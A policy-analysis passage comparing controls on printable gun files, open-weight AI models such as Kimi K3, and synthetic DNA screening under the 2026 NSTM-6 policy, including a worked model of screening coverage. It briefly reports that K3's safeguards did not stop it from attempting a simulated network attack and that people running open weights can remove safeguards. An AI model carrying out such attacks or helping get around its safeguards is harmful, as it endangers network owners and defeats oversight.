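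Even a perfect filter would not affect printers that people already own. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that California's law exempts existing machines. Decker estimates that the world has more than three million 3D printers, up from about 30,000 in 2012. Everytown suggests adding the software to older machines through routine updates, which would reach many ordinary owners but probably few of the people police are worried about. Blocking would become more effective as old machines wore out, much as the kit rule's effect depends on how long old kits stay in circulation.

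Open-source software poses a more awkward problem, because many hobbyists choose, modify or write the programs that run their printers, and a reliable block has to limit that freedom. One design in California's June bill would have made each printer accept jobs from only one approved program, possibly the manufacturer's own. A company could use such a restriction to lock out competing software, whether or not it stopped people from printing guns. The bill also allowed designs compatible with open-source software if they were at least as effective and as hard to defeat. It is not clear that any compatible design could meet that standard, since software that owners can freely change is harder to lock. Engineers who want a DNA-making machine to refuse dangerous jobs face a similar difficulty.

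Critics also object that the software would have to inspect everything people print. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls California's proposal a surveillance scheme in *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026). Barros Farrar reports a fear that governments or companies would later use the same system against other objects, such as protest symbols, repair parts or fan art. She notes that there are no current plans to extend it beyond guns.

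The privacy risk depends on where the file is checked. A printer could check it without sending it to anyone, whereas a check on a company's servers would give the company a copy. New York's law leaves both options open. The subjects it requires the working group to address include performance and resistance to tampering, but not users' privacy. The law also lets the state build a library of gun files and scans of seized weapons to help companies train their detectors, and requires officials to keep it secure.

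Printer controls also face constitutional objections. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought that forcing companies to install particular software might count as compelled speech. It noted, however, that the software is arguably functional, which would weaken such a claim under the Third Circuit's approach. The committee thought the Second Amendment posed little danger to the bill because the bill regulated sales of machines. Two months later, O'Connor relied on a tradition of home gunsmithing when he ruled against ATF, and opponents of printer controls may now cite the same tradition. But California and New York already ban the printing that the software would prevent, so a challenger would probably have to defeat those bans first.

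Gun-rights groups say that determined gunmakers will get round any block, and they are probably right about skilled traffickers. Supporters reply, as Barros Farrar puts it, that laws often change behaviour by removing the easy option. This argument is strongest in the case of teenagers. In 2024 police in Detroit found a 14-year-old running a printed-gun business from home, and a 16-year-old in Des Moines was charged with attempted murder after a shooting with a printed gun. Some teenagers would give up if the family printer blocked the job, though others would find help online.

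Schools and libraries may be the best places to try the software first, as Everytown proposes. The institution owns the printer and wants the restriction, and staff can review a rejected job and approve it if the software made a mistake. A trial there would also produce error rates from real print jobs, which New York's working group will need to judge whether blocking is feasible.

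## 2023–2026: open-weight models and the limits of the comparison

Legislators in New York and California turned to regulating printers because nobody could recall the published gun files. American AI policymakers faced much the same problem in July 2026, when a Chinese company prepared to publish the weights of a model that came close to the best American ones. By then the federal government had been considering open weights for almost three years and had not restricted them.

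### Too little evidence in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on powerful models with public weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, received 332 comments and published the report in July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict weights for the time being and to watch for signs of danger, including how quickly open models caught up with closed ones.

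NTIA considered only marginal risk, the danger that public weights add beyond that of closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and open models already in circulation. Because nobody can undo earlier releases, a restriction does the most good when the next model is much more dangerous than the ones people already have. Judge Davis had reasoned similarly about gun files when he pointed out that Defense Distributed still had unpublished designs.

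By this standard, the agency found little reason to act. It said that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help towards making a chemical or biological weapon than they could find online, and that anyone with a design would still need expertise and laboratory equipment. Models have improved so much since then that the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

NTIA also admitted that, under its approach, proof of danger might arrive only after a model's release, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. Waiting for evidence is sensible for a product that the maker can recall, but a model with released weights would stay in circulation even after researchers showed it was dangerous.

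### An export rule that exempted published weights

In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued the first American export control on model weights. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Companies could not send the weights of these models to China, Russia or other arms-embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies based in a favoured group of countries could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule exempted models whose weights were public.

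The same department requires a licence to post a printable gun file openly, but its rule on model weights would not have covered published weights. An AI company could have released weights to everyone, including people in China, even if it was not allowed to sell them to a Chinese customer.

The exemption made more sense when open models were well behind. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that they trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The British estimate for cyber capabilities in July 2026 put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The two figures measure different things, but the case for ignoring published weights gets weaker as the lag shrinks.

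On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing it. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that officials had been told not to enforce the rule, and that the Commerce Department promised a formal notice and a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* concludes that the control on closed weights was effectively gone.

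A year later the government showed that it could still get a closed model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic removed access for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use a model on a company's server is an export at all. At least one company sued. Whatever its legal merits, the order worked because one company controlled access to the models. It could not have cut off access to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The export rules also make an exception for widely disseminated software.

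### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes K3 as approaching the best American performance at a fraction of the cost. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American state bodies that test AI models, found a larger gap in hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with weak defences. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

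*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported on 20 July that officials were again considering a ban. Three days later, a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models, that is, training its own model on their outputs (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. There was also commercial pressure, because many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones (CNA, 2026, *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge*).

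Technology companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia and Meta were among the early signatories, Google and OpenAI joined within days, and the list grew to more than 200 organisations. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse," but they oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

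Anthropic did not sign. In a company statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because the people who worry him are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would resemble a serial-number rule that only law-abiding hobbyists obey.

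Amodei instead wants mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the risks of a model acting against its developers' intentions). He also supports tighter chip controls and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Testing an open model before release has the advantage that the developer can still decide not to publish it. But he accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective.

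How close this position comes to a ban depends on what happens to a model that fails. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, calls Amodei's statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If regulators refused to allow the release of such models, companies could still publish weaker ones, but the most capable open models would in practice be illegal. Amodei leaves open the possibility that better safeguards would let them pass.

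Both camps have money at stake. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or software that people use with open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios reports that critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

### What the government did next

The letter's supporters got much of what they wanted. In early August, the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies submit closed models for government review before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models once they are released. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes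 it as covering models made by US companies. The government did not publish the framework, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

Officials had earlier considered blacklisting Chinese AI developers and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Some commentators want the government to go further. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, for instance, calls for direct action to weaken China's AI developers.

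A ban might be easier to enforce than the history of gun files suggests. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that people generally get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. This seems right about ordinary users of the largest models. Regulating these companies would not help with copies already downloaded or with servers abroad, and the article accepts that offshore facilities are hard to reach.

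Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July under its own licence, according to the model-auditing group Anzen Research and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence is a weak control once anyone can copy the model. Özcan and colleagues, for example, mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it.

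### If the materials are widely available

Amodei rejects the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. That assumption may hold for software, where the model that finds a flaw can often help repair it. He worries that biology is different, because capable models may let people "quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials", while defence would take years even if it went well.

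If that is right, no control on materials would prevent such an attack. If the attacker needs only ordinary products with many sellers and many innocent buyers, a few suppliers could not block access by refusing to sell, and a seller who wanted to prevent an attack would not know which customer to turn away. The hardware in hybrid guns is hard to control for the same reasons.

But some goods are "widely available" because thousands of shops sell them for ordinary purposes, and others only because nobody has made the sellers check orders. Gun kits were widely available in 2021, and within three years lawsuits and regulation had all but closed the largest maker. Synthetic DNA may be more like a kit than like hardware, if the companies that make it can check their orders. Amodei does not say which kind of availability he means, and only the first would permanently rule out controls on materials.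 He also presents the danger as a worry that testing should settle, not as an established fact.

If he means the first kind, the remaining controls have to apply to the model before its release, as most of his own proposals do. Limits on chips are also material controls. They make it harder to build a powerful model but do nothing about weights that are already public.

An Astral Codex Ten essay argues for waiting to restrict open weights. It expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, so a small disaster will probably come first and governments will then ban open weights in a panic. This is plausible for hacking, which happens every day, but much less reassuring for biological attacks, which the essay acknowledges are so rare that nobody might attempt one until AI can make it catastrophic. A ban after the first disaster would also leave the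 model used in it in circulation.

### Who has compared AI to guns

People on several sides of the argument have borrowed from the gun debate. Astral Codex Ten quotes supporters of open weights as saying that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", and calls them the "good guy with an AI" camp. In July 2026, Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter (*OSD 384*) argued that as technology grows more dangerous, the Second Amendment becomes a better model for defending it than the First, because the Second embraces the idea that dangerous technology should be decentralised. Rozenshtein mentions the gun-file litigation in passing when he discusses whether weights are speech. *The Open-Weight Paradox* instead says that weights are more like encryption than like centrifuges.

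None of them addresses what the regulation of gun parts suggests about material controls on the misuse of AI, so the comparison that follows is not drawn from them. Nobody can recall gun files or model weights once they are published, but the two differ in several ways that matter for regulation.

### One purpose or many

A printable gun file is for making a gun or part of one. *Is Code Protected Speech?* says that Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed with the explicit goal of making the state's power to regulate firearms technologically irrelevant. A ban on printable gun files burdens hobbyists, researchers and people with political reasons for sharing them, but has little effect on most businesses.

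A general-purpose model has many lawful uses. The July letter mentions factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and its signatories include Comcast, DoorDash and Siemens. By July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models. Few of these are near the frontier, so a rule covering only the most capable models would exempt nearly all of them. Even that rule, though, would affect far more innocent people than a ban on gun files does.

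Downloading a model is also weaker evidence of intent than downloading a gun file. Someone who downloads a pistol design is probably at least curious about making a pistol, while someone who downloads K3 could be planning almost anything. A regulator who wants to catch misuse without stopping ordinary use therefore has a stronger reason to look for a physical input that a harmful project needs later and that ordinary users don't buy. But a general-purpose model can assist with many kinds of harm, and each may need a different input or no special input.

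### The cost of the first copy, and who can make it

A small group used a second-hand printer to make the first almost fully printed pistol, according to All3DP's *3D Printed Guns*. Since then, a wide community of hobbyists has produced new designs and improved old ones. No government could have kept printable guns scarce by watching a few companies, because small groups and hobbyists could design the guns themselves.

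Training a leading AI model from scratch takes enormous computing power. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants Washington to promise payments to American developers who build advanced open models, and thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars. He cites a count of 59 significant models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom. Astral Codex Ten also distinguishes between owning a model and being able to build the next one. People who download weights can use them, but this does not give them the ability to train a leading model.

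Governments could therefore require the few developers capable of building these models to test them before publication, a possible point of control that printed guns never had. The obstacle for the United States is jurisdiction, because Hedlin notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, so an American rule on American developers would not cover the models that caused the dispute.

Production is less concentrated than these figures suggest, for two reasons. Distillation lets a developer reach a given level of ability with much less computing power, though Amodei thinks it still leaves Chinese developers a few months behind. Adapting a published model also costs far less than training one, so many more people can make an altered version than an original. NIST (2026) states that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

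### The equipment needed to use the file

A gun file needs only a cheap printer, but the equipment needed to run a model varies widely. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most popular open text models in July 2025, the largest were about 400 times the size of the smallest. Some open models run on a personal device, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, these would take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes.

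The largest open models need expensive or rented machines, but this constraint may not last. NTIA noted in 2024 that newer, smaller models sometimes perform as well as older, larger ones. A capability that requires a data centre this year may later run on a desktop computer, where no cloud company would be monitoring its use.

The equipment also differs in what it produces. A 3D printer makes the part from the file, so a regulator who wants to intervene after the download can control only the printer, its plastic and any bought parts. A computer running a model produces text, code or actions on a network. Someone who uses a model's advice to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do physical work, so a regulator can intervene before the harm occurs, unless all the materials are ordinary ones. A regulator has no such opportunity in a cyberattack, because the computer carries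 out the attack itself.

### A design, or also skill and advice

A gun file describes a shape and sometimes comes with instructions. If a print fails or a part doesn't fit, the user has to learn why from experience or ask somebody. Online communities provide some help, but only when a knowledgeable person chooses to answer.

A model can respond to the specific problem a user describes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 tests of practical laboratory knowledge, including troubleshooting, the best models, some of them open, scored within five percentage points of the company's estimate for human experts. Answering questions well is not the same as getting a novice through months of laboratory work, so the scores are weaker evidence of real danger than they appear, though the models tested are now more than a year old.

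This difference could undermine material controls even where the materials stay hard to get. The rule on kits relied on many would-be buyers lacking the skill or patience to make a frame another way. A person who cannot buy a controlled item might ask a capable model for a substitute, and for help each time the substitute fails. Regulators who judge a control by how many people can get around it today would then overestimate how well it will work once better models are public.

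## 2009–2026: screening orders for synthetic DNA

A person who gets advice on biology from an AI model still needs physical material to act on it, and for much of modern biology that includes synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends them. In synthesis screening, the company compares the sequence with known dangerous ones, called sequences of concern, and checks who the customer is before it ships anything. (Official documents refer to "nucleic acids", which include both DNA and RNA.)

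Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the closest parallel in AI policy to regulating a gun part, because a company can refuse to make the DNA even though its design is public. An industry group agreed on common screening rules in 2009. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that includes outside testing and serious penalties, but it binds only people who take federal research money.

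### Synthetic DNA and the four tests

The claim that synthetic DNA is necessary comes mostly from people who want to control it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that engineering a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic almost always requires synthetic DNA. Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the essay. They and their research partners compared more than 200 other places where a control might apply, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA.

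Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that DNA can be altered in many ways without making it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. IFP partly concedes the point by calling live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint. Synthetic DNA therefore looks necessary for many routes to a biological weapon, but not all.

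The supply of synthetic DNA is far more concentrated than the gun trade, which has many thousands of licence holders. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, with 33 percent in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union. Up to five times as many manufacturers make shorter pieces of DNA.

Suppliers can recognise a dangerous order most easily when it is for synthetic DNA, because each order fully describes the product. A DNA company can see whether a sequence codes for a harmless fluorescent protein or belongs to the smallpox virus. Some people who order dangerous sequences are developing vaccines or tests, so the company also has to judge the customer. This is harder than a gun dealer's background check, because the company has to research the customer's employer and publications itself.

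Bypassing regulated suppliers is also harder with DNA than with guns, for now. A hobbyist can print a gun frame on a cheap machine, but making accurate gene-length DNA still takes sophisticated chemistry and quality control. Machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory could reduce this difficulty.

### Voluntary screening since 2009

In 2002 scientists in New York State showed they could make poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a short fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. By then a few companies were checking orders, but they had no common standard. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the companies arrived at one.

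In 2008 a group founded by German firms circulated a draft code that called for human experts to review suspicious matches. The next year two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list that they would keep updating, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the two companies withdrew the plan. That November they and three other companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to screen sequences and customers, have an expert examine any worrying match, and keep records for eight years.

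The federal government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. It also recommended keeping records for eight years, because prosecutors have that long to charge someone with possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most companies complied. It also noted that federally funded researchers bought a very large share of American gene-length DNA, so the government could pressure sellers by telling its grantees which companies to buy from.

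The Biden administration adopted this idea in its 2024 framework. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that declared that they screened orders. The companies had to keep records for at least three years, but nobody had to test whether their screening worked. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

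Voluntary screening left large gaps. IFP cites a 2025 study suggesting that many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, though critics disputed its methods. IFP says several unpublished studies, including one its own writers worked on, support the general finding, but outsiders can't check them. The economic explanation is convincing even without these studies. A company that screens pays for the work, while the public benefits and competitors can undercut it by skipping the checks. Printer manufacturers had the same reason to ignore requests to block gun parts.

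### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 a group of biologists, technology executives and former officials asked Congress to make screening compulsory. IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation organised their letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces. The signatories wanted the law to cover makers of synthesis machines as well as DNA companies. They also wanted companies to record orders so that investigators could trace a threat that passed the initial check. They argued that people are less likely to misuse what they order if they know it can be traced.

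They called the evidence on the present-day danger from AI "genuinely mixed". They said the case for screening did not depend on any view of AI, though they thought AI was likely to make screening more urgent.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Less than two months later, OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights, but Anthropic did not. Both companies had reasons to support DNA screening. It can stop an order whether the customer got advice from an open model, a closed model or a textbook. It also costs AI companies very little, since DNA companies and their customers would bear most of the expense.

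### What the November 2026 policy requires

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes the terms of the White House policy, officially named NSTM-6, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

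To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

Earlier federal guidance told companies to look for dangerous stretches of 200 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. A lower threshold covers more orders but tends to produce more false alarms, since a short stretch can resemble a dangerous sequence by chance. Regulators who set standards for printer filters face a similar choice. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the policy, told *Science* that some of its key wording is still vague.

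NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the screening systems and the suppliers, so a company can no longer qualify just by saying it complies. Testing matters more for DNA than it would for guns. Researchers could count ghost guns before and after the 2022 rule, but there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a fall in misuse can't show that screening works. Test orders are probably the best available measure of whether it does.

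A violation of the policy can end a grant immediately and bar the recipient from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. These penalties give universities a strong reason to control how their laboratories buy DNA.

### Buyers without federal money

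Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from uncertified suppliers. American gun law puts its main duties on sellers, whereas NSTM-6 regulates buyers through their funding. A similar gun law would require government contractors to use careful dealers but let everyone else buy from other dealers.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, so the gap is smaller than it sounds when measured by research. That share is a poor guide to risk, though, because the policy mainly reaches established scientists, and someone planning an attack does not need a federal grant.

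The policy may still protect against some private buyers. A supplier that wants federally funded customers has to build a screening system, and may find it simpler to use it for everyone. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But suppliers don't have to screen their other customers, and a company with only private customers has little reason to screen at all.

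Two bills in Congress would close the gap by regulating sellers. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would cover any company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules on screening orders and customers, with audits and unannounced tests. Companies that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 and individuals up to $500,000.

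The bill tries to limit the burden on ordinary science by allowing faster reviews for universities with a good record and exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. The signatories of the June letter wanted a duty to keep records, but the version that Cotton and Klobuchar introduced does not expressly include one. Audits might lead companies to keep records, but a clear duty would be safer.

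The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 with support from both parties and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote about them on 12 November. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

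H.R. 3029, a narrower bill on technical standards for screening, passed the House and reached the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). The bill could help NIST with its work, but better standards would not by themselves require private sellers to use them.

### How much coverage is enough

IFP thinks it is too pessimistic to assume that a determined buyer would find the one company that doesn't screen its orders, because the buyer may not know which company that is and may be afraid of approaching one that does. In 2025 IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model how protection grows as more companies screen.

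The model is a Markov chain, which represents a process as a series of stages with a probability for each move from one stage to the next. It begins with a person who wants dangerous DNA. Before the person places an order, they may give up or the police may intervene. Otherwise, the person reaches a company that doesn't screen, one that screens but misses the order, or one that catches it. A company that catches the order refuses it and may report the person to the police. If neither the refusal nor the police stop the person, they can try again.

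IFP reports that patchy screening provides almost no protection, and that raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 percent makes little difference. Protection improves rapidly once more than 50 to 60 percent of companies screen. IFP therefore proposes a 2030 target of more than 80 percent of companies screening, with 90 percent of companies correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It says that 80 percent is not a sharp threshold and that some risk remains even at 90 percent.

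These results assume that the buyer usually cannot tell which sellers screen. Otherwise, high coverage would give much less protection. The modellers also had to choose probabilities for deterrence and arrest with little direct evidence, because nobody is known to have committed the crime. They varied those two probabilities jointly as they changed coverage and detection. The essay does not give the probabilities, but IFP offers the full model on request. If deterrence rises with coverage in the model, part of the steep improvement comes from that assumption. The published curve covers only gene-length DNA ordered by mail, not benchtop machines or live pathogens.

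IFP explains deterrence by comparing DNA screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police find stolen cars, but this comparison also fits IFP's own result poorly. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it. If DNA screening worked the same way, even patchy coverage should help a good deal. The difference probably arises because professional thieves steal many cars and will sooner or later take one with a transmitter, whereas a person seeking dangerous DNA may place only a few orders.

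### A worked illustration

The share of companies that screen orders matters a great deal, but it isn't enough on its own. Suppose 80 percent of companies screen, screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders, and a buyer chooses a company at random. Screening then stops a dangerous order with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the order gets through with probability 0.28.

If screening stops each order with probability 0.72 and a buyer makes three independent tries, all three fail with probability 0.72³, or about 0.37. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore about 0.63. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage.

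| Companies that screen | Chance that a single order gets through | Chance that at least one of three gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% |
| 80% | 28% | 63% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% |

The middle column falls in a straight line. The last column barely changes at first and then drops quickly, which is roughly the pattern IFP describes. Repeated tries are enough to produce this pattern, without assuming anything about deterrence.

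The chance of success depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. If the first refusal ends the attempt, because the police act on a report or the buyer gives up, the chance of success at 80 percent coverage is 0.28. If each refusal has an even chance of ending the attempt, it is about 0.42. Reporting refusals can therefore cut the risk by more than half without better screening software, but only if someone acts on the reports quickly.

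Of the 28 orders that succeed in every 100 single tries, 20 go to companies that don't screen and 8 get past companies that do. If only the screening companies keep records, investigators can look up just those 8. This supports the June letter's demand for a legal duty to record orders and suggests the duty should apply to every seller. The same figures support IFP's view that wider coverage should come before better software. At 80 percent coverage, perfect detection would still let 20 orders through, while full coverage with 90 percent detection would let through 10.

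The buyer's attempts would not be fully independent, because companies that use the same screening tool would tend to catch the same orders. That would lower the buyer's chances. Success here also means only that one parcel arrives, and the buyer would still have to do much difficult laboratory work.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer, like a 3D printer, lets the user make the controlled object, so there may be no order for a supplier to refuse. In 2004, long before the machines were common, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed licensing synthesis instruments and their chemicals. By 2022, people commenting on draft federal guidance were asking how anyone would screen jobs once a machine was in a customer's hands.

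Under NSTM-6, the machine itself must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks. New York wants a very similar rule for 3D printers, but such a rule looks more feasible for DNA. A DNA synthesizer receives the exact sequence, which software can compare with a list of known dangerous ones, while a printer's software has to determine whether an unfamiliar shape is a gun part or a pipe fitting.

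The market for DNA synthesizers is also easier to regulate than the market for 3D printers. IFP describes the number of synthesizers in use as small, whereas there are already millions of 3D printers, many of them in private homes. Laboratories that depend on federal grants have a strong reason to buy a compliant synthesizer, while hobbyists choosing a 3D printer face no similar pressure.

Older machines are a weakness in both cases. The November policy applies to new synthesizers. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require them to, and Gronvall told *Science* that the machines already in use remain open to abuse. This is a good argument for acting while few synthesizers are in use. Regulators acted on gun kits only after companies had sold hundreds of thousands of them, and IFP says that building controls into synthesizers now would be far easier than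 adding them to thousands of machines later. In June 2026, IFP reported that no one was working full-time on the problem.

### Objections and replies

Compulsory screening could help large companies at the expense of small ones. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, support a mandate but warn that big firms can afford compliance more easily and might shape the rules to suit themselves. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replies in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that several free screening tools already exist and that many companies want a mandate.

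Free software solves only part of the problem, because checking customers costs more than checking sequences. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the human check adds between 7 and 20 percent and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2 percent. If AI-assisted checks save as much in ordinary use, the objection about cost is much weaker.

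Customers also worry about trade secrets, since an order can reveal what a company is developing. SecureDNA, a free system that began at MIT, encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them, so the screening service does not see the customer's design and the customer cannot read the list. Designers of printer filters, who face similar privacy objections, could learn from this approach.

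A fixed list goes out of date as AI improves at designing new biological sequences. Mehta and Hopkins think regulators should test what a screening system can recognise, instead of only specifying which list it must use, and NIST has been developing such tests. Some companies are also trying to predict what a sequence would do, so that they can flag dangerous sequences even when they are new. This seems the right direction, though it depends on screening tools improving as fast as design tools.

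The November policy gives NIST extensive duties but makes them "subject to the availability of funding." Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he told *Science* that NIST has little time and no guarantee of funding. A future president could also revise the policy. A law would be harder to undo, but it would still need money for testing.

American rules have limited reach abroad, where most companies that sell gene-length DNA are based. Mehta and Hopkins reply that American buyers account for roughly 30 to 40 percent of purchases worldwide, so foreign companies have a reason to meet American standards. They estimate that rules covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders. By IFP's own model, that would be too little without action elsewhere. The European Union is considering a law that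 would require screening, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance. China has no national screening policy, though some of its largest DNA companies belong to the industry consortium and say they screen.

Sceptics doubt that the threat justifies screening. Some biologists have long argued that practical skill, which people learn at the bench and can't easily write down, is a bigger barrier than access to DNA. A trial that Sentinel Bio helped fund, which followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work, gives them some support. It found that AI models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus. But the participants with AI did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks, and models have become much more capable since then. As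 people become able to learn more of these skills from models instead of skilled colleagues, it matters more to control access to DNA.

Screening is also cheap compared with a pandemic. IFP cites an estimate that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 it spent on compulsory screening. Any such figure depends on a guess about how likely a deliberate pandemic is, but screening costs so little that even a small reduction in risk could justify it.

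Screening would not help against the attack Amodei fears if that attack needed only widely available materials. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, including a natural one.

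## 2022–2026: controls on AI chips, and misuse that needs no special material

Unlike synthetic DNA, which matters to one kind of misuse, advanced chips matter to nearly everything people do with AI, so controlling them might seem to limit every kind of misuse. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China since October 2022.

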